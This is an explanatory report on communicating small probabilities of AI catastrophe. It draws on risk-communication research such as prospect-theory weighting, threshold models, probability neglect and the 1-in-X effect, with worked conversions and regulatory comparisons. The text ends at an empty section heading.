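# Communicating small probabilities of AI catastrophe to policymakers and the public

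## What is being communicated, and what would count as success

Some AI researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies publish estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of the ministers, civil servants, voters and others who hear these estimates cannot check them, but still have to decide how much to do in response. Researchers in risk communication, who study how people understand statements about danger, have spent decades testing ways to present probabilities. Most of their experiments concern health risks, such as the side effects of a drug or the chance that a cancer returns. Before applying the findings to AI, one has to ask what kind of claim a probability of AI catastrophe is, and what a communicator could reasonably hope listeners will do with it.

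People outside specialist circles now discuss the risk of AI catastrophe. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported in September that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Readers can't tell from that phrase how large the chance is, because one in a billion and 99% are both non-zero.

### A degree of belief about a single event

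A doctor's statement that 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes each year is based on counts of people. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe rest on theoretical argument and expert judgment, because no such catastrophe has happened and the worst kinds could happen only once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for producing these estimates.

A number of this kind is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes something rather than measuring a rate in the world. It still has a definite meaning. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.5% considers the catastrophe as likely as drawing a black ball at random from an urn that holds 5 black balls and 995 white ones, and would have no preference between betting on either for the same prize. The bet works better as a thought experiment than as a real wager, because someone who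 bet correctly on extinction would be unlikely to collect. Two well-informed people can hold very different subjective probabilities without either having miscounted anything. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, gives 10% to 20%, and Scribner quotes him calling such figures a "gut feeling". Whether gut feelings of this sort belong in policy is disputed.

Standard advice in health communication is to name the reference class, meaning the set of cases from which a frequency comes, but AI catastrophe has none. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) tells designers of aids for patients always to name it, and gives the antidepressant fluoxetine as one example. A doctor who mentions a 30–50% chance of sexual problems means 30–50% of patients on the drug, but some patients take it to mean 30% of their own sexual encounters.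 If the risk of extinction from AI is given as "5 in 1,000", a reader used to drug leaflets will probably think of five people harmed and 995 unharmed, although extinction would kill everyone. The thousand can only be imaginary, such as a thousand ways the century might go, with extinction in five of them.

A person can also be more or less sure of the number itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the probability inside a claim from confidence in the reasoning behind it. Its example is a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in 20, and who might therefore forecast sun and add "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The urn comparison leaves out this second kind of doubt, because everybody knows how many black balls the urn holds and only the draw is random. Trevena and colleagues call the randomness of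 the draw aleatory uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. With AI most of the uncertainty is epistemic, and readers can't tell from a figure of 0.5% alone whether it came from a year of modelling or a quick guess.

### The event, the period and the condition

A bare "10% risk from AI" has no clear meaning, because it leaves out what happens, by when, and on what assumptions.

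The outcome causes the most confusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that no humans remain. After irreversible collapse, people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost any meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. Humanity could be disempowered in this sense even if everyone were alive and rich.

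Two broader terms overlap with these. An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster on the scale of mass death. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and p(doom) is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A probability for one kind of catastrophe cannot stand in for a probability of the other, because each can happen without the other. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one if the world recovered. If AI permanently disempowered humanity without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI catastrophe under this definition.

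Public statements constantly mix estimates of different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts several in neighbouring sentences. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance that AI turns out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In a survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. Only the survey result mentions extinction, and it assumes that such AI is built. A hurried reader could also easily mistake the 38%, which is a share of researchers, for the probability of the outcome.

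Some of the effects of wording are plain arithmetic. Adding outcomes with an "or" can only raise a probability or leave it where it was, so "extinction or severe disempowerment" must be at least as likely as extinction alone. A longer period works the same way. A condition can push the figure up or down, and the overall probability is an average over the cases:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if C) × P(C) + P(catastrophe if not C) × P(not C)

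Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% if AI development goes ahead unimpeded and 2% if governments intervene, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. Their unconditional probability is 6%. A newspaper could print any of these figures and quote the person correctly.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and told them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer before the talk was in the band around 50%. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers answered the same question without that assumption, and their median was 5%. Kestin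 and Soares list the added assumption among the possible reasons for the gap, along with an audience that had chosen to attend a talk on AI extinction. We can't tell from the two medians how much each factor contributed to the tenfold difference.

Some forecasting questions define the outcome more precisely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 170 people, half of them specialists and half superforecasters (people with a top record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). One of its questions, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces, concerned the probability that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, by the end of 2100. A referee could determine whether that had happened, but would find it much harder to judge whether "severe disempowerment" had.

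### One risk in five notations

A 0.5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, a figure used here purely for illustration, can also be written as 5 in 1,000 (the frequency format) or 1 in 200 (the 1-in-X format). To convert a percentage to the 1-in-X format, divide 100 by it, so X here is 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200.

Describing the same risk in words, such as "very unlikely", loses information. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten trials on the side effects of medicines and found that people took the usual verbal descriptions to mean higher probabilities than the numbers they stood for. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, alone or beside words, helped readers tell low probabilities from high ones better than words alone did. The lowest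 answer that Kestin and Soares offered was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Respondents who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 200 had to tick the same box as those who put it at zero, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%.

The fifth notation uses orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1 in 100 is one order of magnitude larger than 1 in 1,000 and two larger than 1 in 10,000. People who work with small risks compare them this way because subtracting one from another makes large differences look small. For example, 0.1% and 0.0001% differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the first risk is a thousand times the second.

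| Percentage | Count out of 1 million | 1 in X | Factors of ten below certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 6 |

A logarithmic scale can show the last column as a picture. It gives every factor of ten the same length, though it cannot show zero. On an ordinary metre rule running from 0 to 100%, the 0.5% mark is 5 millimetres from the bottom, and everything below it in the table has to fit into those 5 millimetres. On a logarithmic metre rule running from 1 in a million to certainty, 0.5% is about 62 centimetres up. That height depends heavily on where the designer chooses to start the scale. If it starts at 1 in 1,000, the same risk is about 23 centimetres up.

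Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (1992), suggests a way to picture the differences between small probabilities in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. A pound of sugar holds about a million grains, so one in a million is the chance of picking one particular grain. By the same comparison, 1 in 10,000 is the chance of picking one of 100 particular grains, and 0.5% is the chance of picking one of 5,000, which would fill roughly half a teaspoon.

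### Whether such a risk is small

People in the field disagree about both the probability of AI catastrophe and whether to call it small. Among the best-known estimates, the low end is about 1 in 260, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, and many others are above 1 in 10. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 26, even though the people who made them considered much the same arguments.

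Regulators of ordinary hazards work with probabilities several rows further down the table. The Health and Safety Executive set 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that any member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial plant, and 1 in 100,000 a year as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. It considered a risk of about 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable", meaning that further spending to reduce it would be unreasonable.

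These thresholds are per year, and the AI estimates run to 2100, so comparing them directly is wrong by nearly two orders of magnitude. Spread evenly over the 74 years that remain, 1 in 260 becomes roughly 1 in 19,000 a year, and 10% becomes roughly 1 in 700. (For extinction, unlike a reactor accident, each person's own risk equals the risk of the event.) The low estimate is then within the British limit but about fifty times the broadly acceptable level, and the 10% estimate is 14 times the limit. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because few people expect AI risk to be spread evenly across the years, and the Executive judged accidents with very many victims by a separate standard. But it does make "small" an awkward word for a probability like 0.5%, which is small in the everyday sense but not compared with the risk regulators allow from a chemical works.

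### The measures of success

Researchers who test a format measure several different outcomes, all of which are easy to call understanding. Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of 316 articles on presenting health probabilities to lay people, carefully separates these outcomes. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers comprehension, including recall (whether readers can still give the number once they no longer have the text) and contrast (whether they can pick the largest of several risks). Its companion, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), covers reactions: how big the probability seems, how worried readers are, what they intend to do or actually do, and whether they trust the information. It also covers discrimination, which is whether people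 respond differently to different numbers.

Support for policies also matters as a measure of success for AI catastrophe, because a voter who learns of an extinction risk can do little alone except back or oppose what governments do, while a patient who learns of a heart risk can take a pill. The health literature has no close equivalent of this measure, and it covers other outcomes unevenly. Of some 465 findings in the second article, Ancker and colleagues count 282 on perceived probability and worry, 67 on intentions and behaviour, 16 on trust and 14 on discrimination. They judged most of the evidence on recall, contrast and the other comprehension tests weak or insufficient.

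A format can do well on one measure and badly on another. One study in the systematic review *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* found that people who saw their risk as an icon array (a grid of symbols with the affected share coloured in) recalled it less well immediately afterwards than people who saw numbers, but the difference had disappeared two or three weeks later. Another found that graphs reduced worry without making people feel more reassured. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reported that giving the number of people likely to survive, instead of the number likely to die, made the risk less worrying. An exploratory result suggested that it also made the risk harder to understand. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) report that relative differences ("twice the risk")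 change people's intentions more, while absolute differences ("from 0.5% to 1%") help them calculate correctly. They conclude that no format is best for every purpose, so saying that a format "works" means little without naming the purpose. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* follows the better practice of measuring outcomes separately. After participants read a text, it measured their feelings, their recall of the number, how reliable they thought the number was, and how trustworthy they thought the writers were.

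### Panic and neglect

The two outcomes that communicators fear are less clearly defined than any of these measures, and people often invoke them without evidence. The Health and Safety Executive recorded that some experts thought public discussion of industrial risk merely stirred up objections to things that did not really bother anyone. Testing such a fear requires defining the outcome precisely enough that observations could show the fear to be wrong.

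Neglect and panic can mostly be detected by testing whether people respond differently to different probabilities. An experiment could tell four groups that the risk is 1 in 10 million (about the yearly risk of death by lightning), 0.5%, 5% or 50%, then ask each group how worried they are and which precautions they support. If the 0.5% group answered like the 1-in-10-million group, that would indicate neglect. Panic would show up as the 0.5% group answering like the 50% group, or as reactions that a 0.5% risk could not justify on any interpretation, such as lasting loss of sleep or emptying a pension fund. Worry alone is not a sign of panic, since some worry about a 1-in-200 chance of extinction seems reasonable.

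A calm response doesn't prove that someone is neglecting the risk either. The Health and Safety Executive distinguishes tolerating a risk, which means living with it while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, from regarding it as negligible. One official may remember the 0.5% figure, believe it, and still judge pandemic preparedness to be a higher priority. Another may give the same ranking because they rejected the source and never believed the figure. A study would have to ask about belief separately to tell them apart. In psychology, "probability neglect" means reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is, which tends to produce panic rather than calm.

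### Informing and persuading

A message informs readers if they can use the number afterwards, whichever way their opinions move, and persuades them if their opinions move the way the sender wanted. A fair test of a sender's purpose is whether the sender would count it as a success if readers became less worried. For example, an accurate account of the superforecasters' estimate should reduce the worry of someone who had believed there was a 50% chance of extinction.

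It is harder to measure whether people have been well informed about AI risk than about medical risk. Researchers can compare a patient's beliefs about a drug with the measured rate of side effects. There is no measured rate of AI catastrophe, so researchers can only check whether readers understood the estimate, including what event it refers to, what period it covers, what conditions it assumes and how confident the estimator was.

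Greg Kestin and Nate Soares measured how far a talk persuaded its audience. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated and put counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median risk estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their confidence rose more than the other respondents'. The questionnaire had no item on whether these 15 could restate the arguments on either side, or had noticed that their answer assumed AI development without outside intervention.

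## Theory: why small probabilities are both exaggerated and ignored

Someone who hears that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 may react as though it were much higher, or may ignore it. Researchers have good evidence of both reactions to other unlikely disasters. Households buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, yet many homeowners on flood plains turn down flood cover even when the government subsidises it. A communicator needs to know which reaction to expect, because a format designed to make an exaggerated risk seem smaller would lead people who already ignore the risk to take it even less seriously.

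Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, argues that people first judge how likely an event is and then decide how much weight to give that likelihood when they act. They often misjudge the likelihood. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate the number of deaths from rare causes. Stating the probability can correct this error if the audience believes the figure. It can't be relied on to correct an error in weighting, because people overweight small risks even in experiments that give them the exact odds. Barberis also doubts that overweighting is always an error, since someone can know the odds and still care more about the worst case than the average loss would warrant.

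### Overweighting

The standard account of the second step comes from prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose between risks rather than how they ought to. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money, and worked out from the choices what each gamble was worth to them. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400, which is an average loss of $4, about as bad as losing $14 for certain.

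Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to answers like these:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the decision weight, which is how heavily the outcome counts in the person's choice. The parameter γ sets how much the curve bends. When γ is 1, weights equal probabilities. The median estimate for losses was 0.69.

For a 1% risk, the numerator, 0.01^0.69, is about 0.042 and the denominator is about 1.05, so the weight is about 4%. For a 0.01% risk, the weight is about 0.17%.

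| Stated probability | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0072% | 72 |

The curve exaggerates small risks but shrinks the ratios between them. A 1% risk is a hundred times as likely as a 0.01% risk but gets only about 23 times the weight. At the low end, cutting a probability tenfold cuts its weight only about fivefold.

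The bottom three rows are extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman used no probability below 1%, and they call the curve a reasonably good approximation only between 5% and 95%. If we extend it downwards, the exaggeration grows without limit as the probability shrinks, and the curve implies that people treat a one-in-a-billion risk as about 600 times likelier than it is. They also expected people to avoid small risks of loss only "provided the outcomes are not extreme", which excludes human extinction.

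Even within the tested range, people don't give a probability one fixed weight. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) gave students either plain gambles or decisions about insuring their luggage, with the same odds and sums. As the probability of loss rose, the share of cautious choices fell from 90% to 17% for the gambles but only from 100% to 60% for the insurance. Kusev and colleagues attribute the extra caution to how easily the event comes to mind, even for people who have the odds in front of them. People have no AI catastrophe to remember, but many have seen films about one, and it is hard to say whether the lack of memories or the films would affect their judgment more.

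### Thresholds

In a threshold model, people treat any risk below some level as zero. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, proposed this as one explanation for why players in their main game preferred to insure against likely small losses over unlikely large ones. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, describes the game. Players imagined drawing a ball from an urn and lost points if it was blue. The urns ranged from one with 1 blue ball and 999 red, where drawing blue meant losing 1,000 points, to one with 250 blue and 750 red, where it meant losing 4. Insurance cost 1 point for every urn, which was exactly the average loss. If players had overweighted small probabilities, they should have most wanted to insure against the 1-in-1,000 loss.

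Slovic and colleagues also offered a rival explanation, in which people don't ignore the probability. They suggested that each extra point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 250 times as bad as losing 4.

The result did not hold when Theil gave 118 students in Vienna the same probabilities as losses per thousand and stated the losses in money. Of these students, 60% insured against the 1-in-1,000 loss and only 28% against the 1-in-4 loss. Theil concludes that the original preference was an artefact of the urns and points. That seems right about the game, though 40% of the Vienna students still left the largest loss uninsured at a fair price.

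Evidence from outside the laboratory that people ignore small probabilities is harder to explain away. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Many of the uninsured expected no federal aid, so the hope of a government bailout does not fully explain why they went without insurance. They said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic find this understandable, because people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and would get nothing done if they attended to every remote threat. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) shows that the pattern has lasted, citing the US disaster agency's estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by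 Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance.

However, surveys like these can't isolate a threshold. Many of the homeowners knew little about how likely a flood was, or didn't know what insurance they could buy, so some of what looks like ignoring a known risk was a lack of information.

In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) model people who don't know the true probability of a rare event. Finding it out takes effort, and people don't think the effort worthwhile if the event is sufficiently unlikely. If this is right, an agency could help by publishing a trustworthy figure, which would spare people that effort. This is less promising for AI, because the published estimates disagree so widely.

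No one has found a single threshold that fits all the behaviour. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) applies the idea to American drivers, fewer than 20% of whom wore seat belts at the time. A single car trip carried about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of a fatal accident. But homeowners also disregard floods with a 1% chance each year, while most of Theil's students paid to avoid a 0.1% risk. If the threshold can vary this much, the model can fit almost any result after the fact.

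Small probabilities may be both exaggerated and ignored partly because different people respond to them in opposite ways. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. The average bid was close to the average loss at every probability except the lowest, 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. The split appeared again when the loss was $40. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, found that people who overpaid to insure against a small risk were more concerned than people who ignored it, but that their estimates of the probability didn't explain the difference.

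### Strong emotion

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people pay little attention to how likely an outcome is when it stirs intense emotion. Standard prospect theory, by contrast, gives a 1% risk the same weight whether the loss is a sum of money or something gruesome.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that distinguishes the two theories. Some people imagined facing a $20 penalty, and others a short, painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid the penalty, people would pay 18 times as much when the chance was 99% as when it was 1%, which is fairly close to the ratio of about 24 between the decision weights on Tversky and Kahneman's curve. To avoid the shock, the median person would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, a ratio of about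 1.4, which is too small for any plausible version of the curve to produce.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran a similar test at much lower probabilities. They asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the median was $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $25 for 1 in a million. Other students read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful", and their medians were $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller. The groups were too small for this reversal to mean anything; one had only 13 students. Sunstein and Zeckhauser count the fourfold gap under the plain description as insensitivity, because the risks differed tenfold, but the 1992 curve would give about the same gap if it held at probabilities this low.

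Hazardous substances can provoke outrage as well as fear. In a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues that Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite, people responded the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in a million risk, but they did distinguish between levels of risk from radon in their own basements. Discussing a danger can also raise concern, even when most of the discussion is reassuring, apparently because it helps people picture the harm. If that holds for AI, telling television viewers that the risk is only 1 in 1,000 could make them more worried.

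Sunstein's claim about probability neglect is narrower than the name suggests. Large differences in probability often do matter to people, though less than they should, and people pay more attention to likelihood once they can see what they would give up for a precaution. Frequent flyers, for instance, are less willing to give up time and money for a small gain in airline safety. Sunstein also allows that people who neglect probability may treat a real risk as if it didn't exist, which looks much like ignoring risks below a threshold probability. And focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. A voter could use this argument to defend disregarding a disputed AI estimate and considering only how bad the outcome would be.

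*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) comes closest to the situation of someone reading about AI risk. The study offered participants insurance against very unlikely losses of large sums of money, and left the probability vague for some of them. Many people paid nothing, and many paid surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. Multiplying the vague probability by 1,000 barely changed what people would pay. The amount depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

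### Learning odds from experience

All of these experiments gave people some information about the odds. People often have to learn about a risk from experience instead, and then they tend to make the opposite error. Barberis describes a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues in which participants received no figures but could sample outcomes from each gamble as often as they liked before choosing between the gambles. They gave rare outcomes too little weight.

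Some of this underweighting is luck in sampling. Someone who samples 100 times from a gamble with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster has a 90% chance of never seeing one. But sampling error doesn't explain all of the underweighting, and Barberis describes the rest as unsettled. There are also exceptions. One explanation for the high returns on shares is that investors give too much weight to the few crashes they have lived through.

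Chaudhry and colleagues cite studies in which people who had both a stated probability and their own experience gradually stopped using the stated probability. Homeowners who go years without a flood let their insurance lapse, though a recent flood makes them more attentive for a while. But experience doesn't always override a stated probability. In Chaudhry and colleagues' own experiments, stating the risk over a longer period kept its effect even as people gained experience.

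So far, people have only experienced years without an AI catastrophe. Those years may feel like evidence of safety, but they are weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000, and weaker still if the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. Extinction can't leave people with memories of a near miss, as a flood can, although smaller AI disasters could.

### Tiny chances of losing everything

In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tested probabilities in the range relevant to this report. In their first experiment, 519 Americans each received a fixed payment of $1.25 and between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand. Each person chose once between a safer option and a riskier one that offered larger gains.

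For 266 of the participants, the safer option carried no risk, and the riskier one carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing every point. The other 253 could lose everything with either option, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the safer one and 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one. Perfors and Van Dam set the gains so that in both groups the two options were worth the same on average to someone with 5,000 points. People with more points than that should have chosen the safer option, and people with fewer should have chosen the riskier one.

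The test statistics imply that about 56% of the first group, where only one option carried a risk of ruin, chose the safer option, while about 69% of the second group, where both options did, chose the riskier one. The number of points people could lose made no detectable difference. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people noticed whether an option carried a risk of ruin but mostly ignored how large the risk was. People in the second group treated the two risks as equal, although one was 15 times the other, and chose the larger gain. Low evaluability (having nothing to compare a number with) can't easily explain this, because both options were on the screen together.

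The result counts against both older theories. If people rounded 1 in 1,000 down to zero, the first group should have chosen the larger gain too. If people overweighted it, the second group should have chosen the safer option. For a person with 5,000 points, the riskier option's extra gains were worth about 7 points on average, but under the 1992 curve its extra risk should have felt like a loss of about 47.

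A second experiment, with 485 new people, made the chances of ruin ten times larger, so that the safer option was clearly better for everyone. Preferences flipped again. Roughly 60% chose the safe option when only the other carried a risk of ruin, but 57% chose the riskier option when both did. Participants also picked a strategy for 2,000 rounds of the same choice. In the second experiment, people facing two risky options no longer favoured the riskier one for the long run, which suggests that they had registered the difference to some extent.

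"Everything" in these experiments was at most 70 cents, and the first group's caution in the first experiment barely reached statistical significance. Perfors and Van Dam call the work preliminary. I don't expect the exact percentages to carry over to anything as grave as extinction, but the flip appeared twice.

### Predictions for a 1 in 1,000 chance of AI catastrophe

Suppose a government adviser reads that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1 in 1,000. If the 1992 curve holds for probabilities that small, the adviser will treat the risk as about 0.84%, or 1 in 120, and would give an estimate of 1 in 100 roughly five times as much weight. A threshold model predicts that the adviser will not respond if 1 in 1,000 is below their threshold, but will respond suddenly if a later estimate crosses it. If the adviser neglects probability, a vivid account of the catastrophe will produce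 a strong response that is nearly the same at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 100. Underweighting from experience should develop slowly, as the adviser hears similar warnings year after year and no catastrophe happens.

The findings of Perfors and Van Dam suggest that an adviser who sees slowing AI down as free of catastrophic risk is likely to favour caution. If an opponent then points out that slowing down has its own tiny chance of disaster, perhaps because a cure for some future pandemic arrives too late, the adviser may treat the two risks as cancelling out and decide based on the economic benefits, even if one risk is many times larger than the other.

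The overweighting account predicts that people give a 1 in 1,000 chance too much attention, whereas the threshold account predicts that they give it none. Overweighting and probability neglect both imply that people will overreact, but under probability neglect, changing the number makes little difference. The findings on description and experience conflict partly because they apply at different times. The same adviser could overweight an estimate on first reading it and discount it after ten years without a catastrophe.

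The threshold and probability-neglect accounts can both be right if they describe different people, and at low probabilities the insurance experiments with real money best support that reading. If so, average responses can mislead. Suppose 58% of an audience treated a 1-in-1,000 risk as zero and the other 42% treated it as 2%. The average would be 0.84%, which is what the weighting curve predicts. A survey that reported only this average would show the audience exaggerating the risk about eightfold, when most people had ignored it and the rest had exaggerated it twentyfold.

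## Experiments on numbers: percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

A 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe can also be written as 0.1% or 10 in 10,000, but people in experiments respond differently to these formats. Most of these experiments measured how large the risk seemed to participants rather than what they did about it.

### How strong the evidence is

The broadest summary is the Making Numbers Meaningful review, published as a series in the journal MDM Policy & Practice in 2025. Earlier reviewers had struggled to compare results because studies tested so many formats in so many ways, so Ancker and colleagues sorted the studies by what the reader had to do. In a "point" task, the reader takes in a single probability, such as the chance that a cancer returns. In a "difference" task, the reader looks at the gap between two probabilities, such as the chance with and without a drug. Other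 tasks involve combining several probabilities or following a trend. Reading that the chance of extinction from AI is 0.5% is a point task, while reading that a treaty would cut it from 0.5% to 0.3% is a difference task and may need a different format.

The reviewers then broke each study into findings, one for each pair of formats and each outcome, so that a study comparing three formats on three outcomes produced nine. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, put the total at 1,119. A panel scored each finding for credibility from 1 to 10, and graded the evidence on each question by how credible the findings were and how well they agreed. These are the main grades for numbers in point tasks:

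| Comparison | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in X against other numbers | Perceived probability and worry | Strong: 1 in X seems larger |
| Percentages against counts out of 100, 1,000 and so on | Perceived probability | Strong: no difference |
| Larger against smaller denominators | Perceived probability and worry | Insufficient: findings conflict |
| 1 in X against other numbers | Intentions and behaviour | Moderate: 1 in X has more effect |
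| Percentages against other numbers | Trust | Weak: no difference |
| Matching against differing denominators | Calculation | Moderate to strong: matching helps |

The first grade is based on 22 findings, 16 of which showed the effect. The findings are not all independent, because two groups of researchers produced many of them, and an experiment that measured both perceived probability and worry could count twice.

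There is much less evidence on behaviour. Researchers usually record people's reactions to a format straight after reading, and few follow them long enough to see what they do. Even the findings classed as behaviour mostly rely on what people said they had done or would do. The reviews also stop at 2020 and exclude studies of professionals and of topics other than health, so they can't show how a civil servant would read an estimate about AI.

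### The 1-in-X effect

The research on this effect began with *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011), which describes seven experiments in Italy. In the first, 63 women at a maternity ward imagined they had booked a trip to Kenya and read about the risk of catching malaria there. Half read that it was 1 in 200 and half that it was 5 in 1,000. Both are 0.5%, but the "1 in 200" group thought the risk was larger and said they would worry more (5.2 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). They did not think malaria was any more severe.

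The next four experiments varied the disease and the numbers to find out what caused the difference.

| Risk | First format and mean rating | Second format and mean rating | Points on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1 in 200: 3.8 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 | 7 |
| Hepatitis A | 1 in 200: 3.9 | 5 in 1,000: 2.9 | 7 |
| Down syndrome | 1 in 12: 7.5 | 10 in 120: 6.2 | 11 |
| Down syndrome | 3 in 48: 3.9 | 10 in 160: 3.7 | 7 |
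| Domestic violence | 2 in 5: 5.0 | 40 in 100: 4.9 | 7 |

The gap appeared only when one of the numerators was 1. The last two rows show no reliable difference, although their denominators also differ. Pighin and colleagues then tried two ways to remove the gap. They asked people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar holding either 1 red and 199 white balls or 5 red and 995 white, but "1 in 200" still seemed larger. An icon array removed the gap in their final experiment.

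They also gave the malaria question to 56 doctors, who rated the two versions identically on average. The study was too small to show that people who use probabilities at work are unaffected, because its margin of error was 0.7 points either way, as large as the gap among the maternity patients.

The effect shrank when other researchers tried to repeat it. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which found no statistically significant difference. Pooling these with the Italian experiments gave 11 comparisons, 1,131 people and an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.42. Hedges' g is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At 0.42, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read "1 in X" would give the higher rating about 62% of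 the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. People who were good with numbers were just as susceptible as everyone else.

### From perception to decisions

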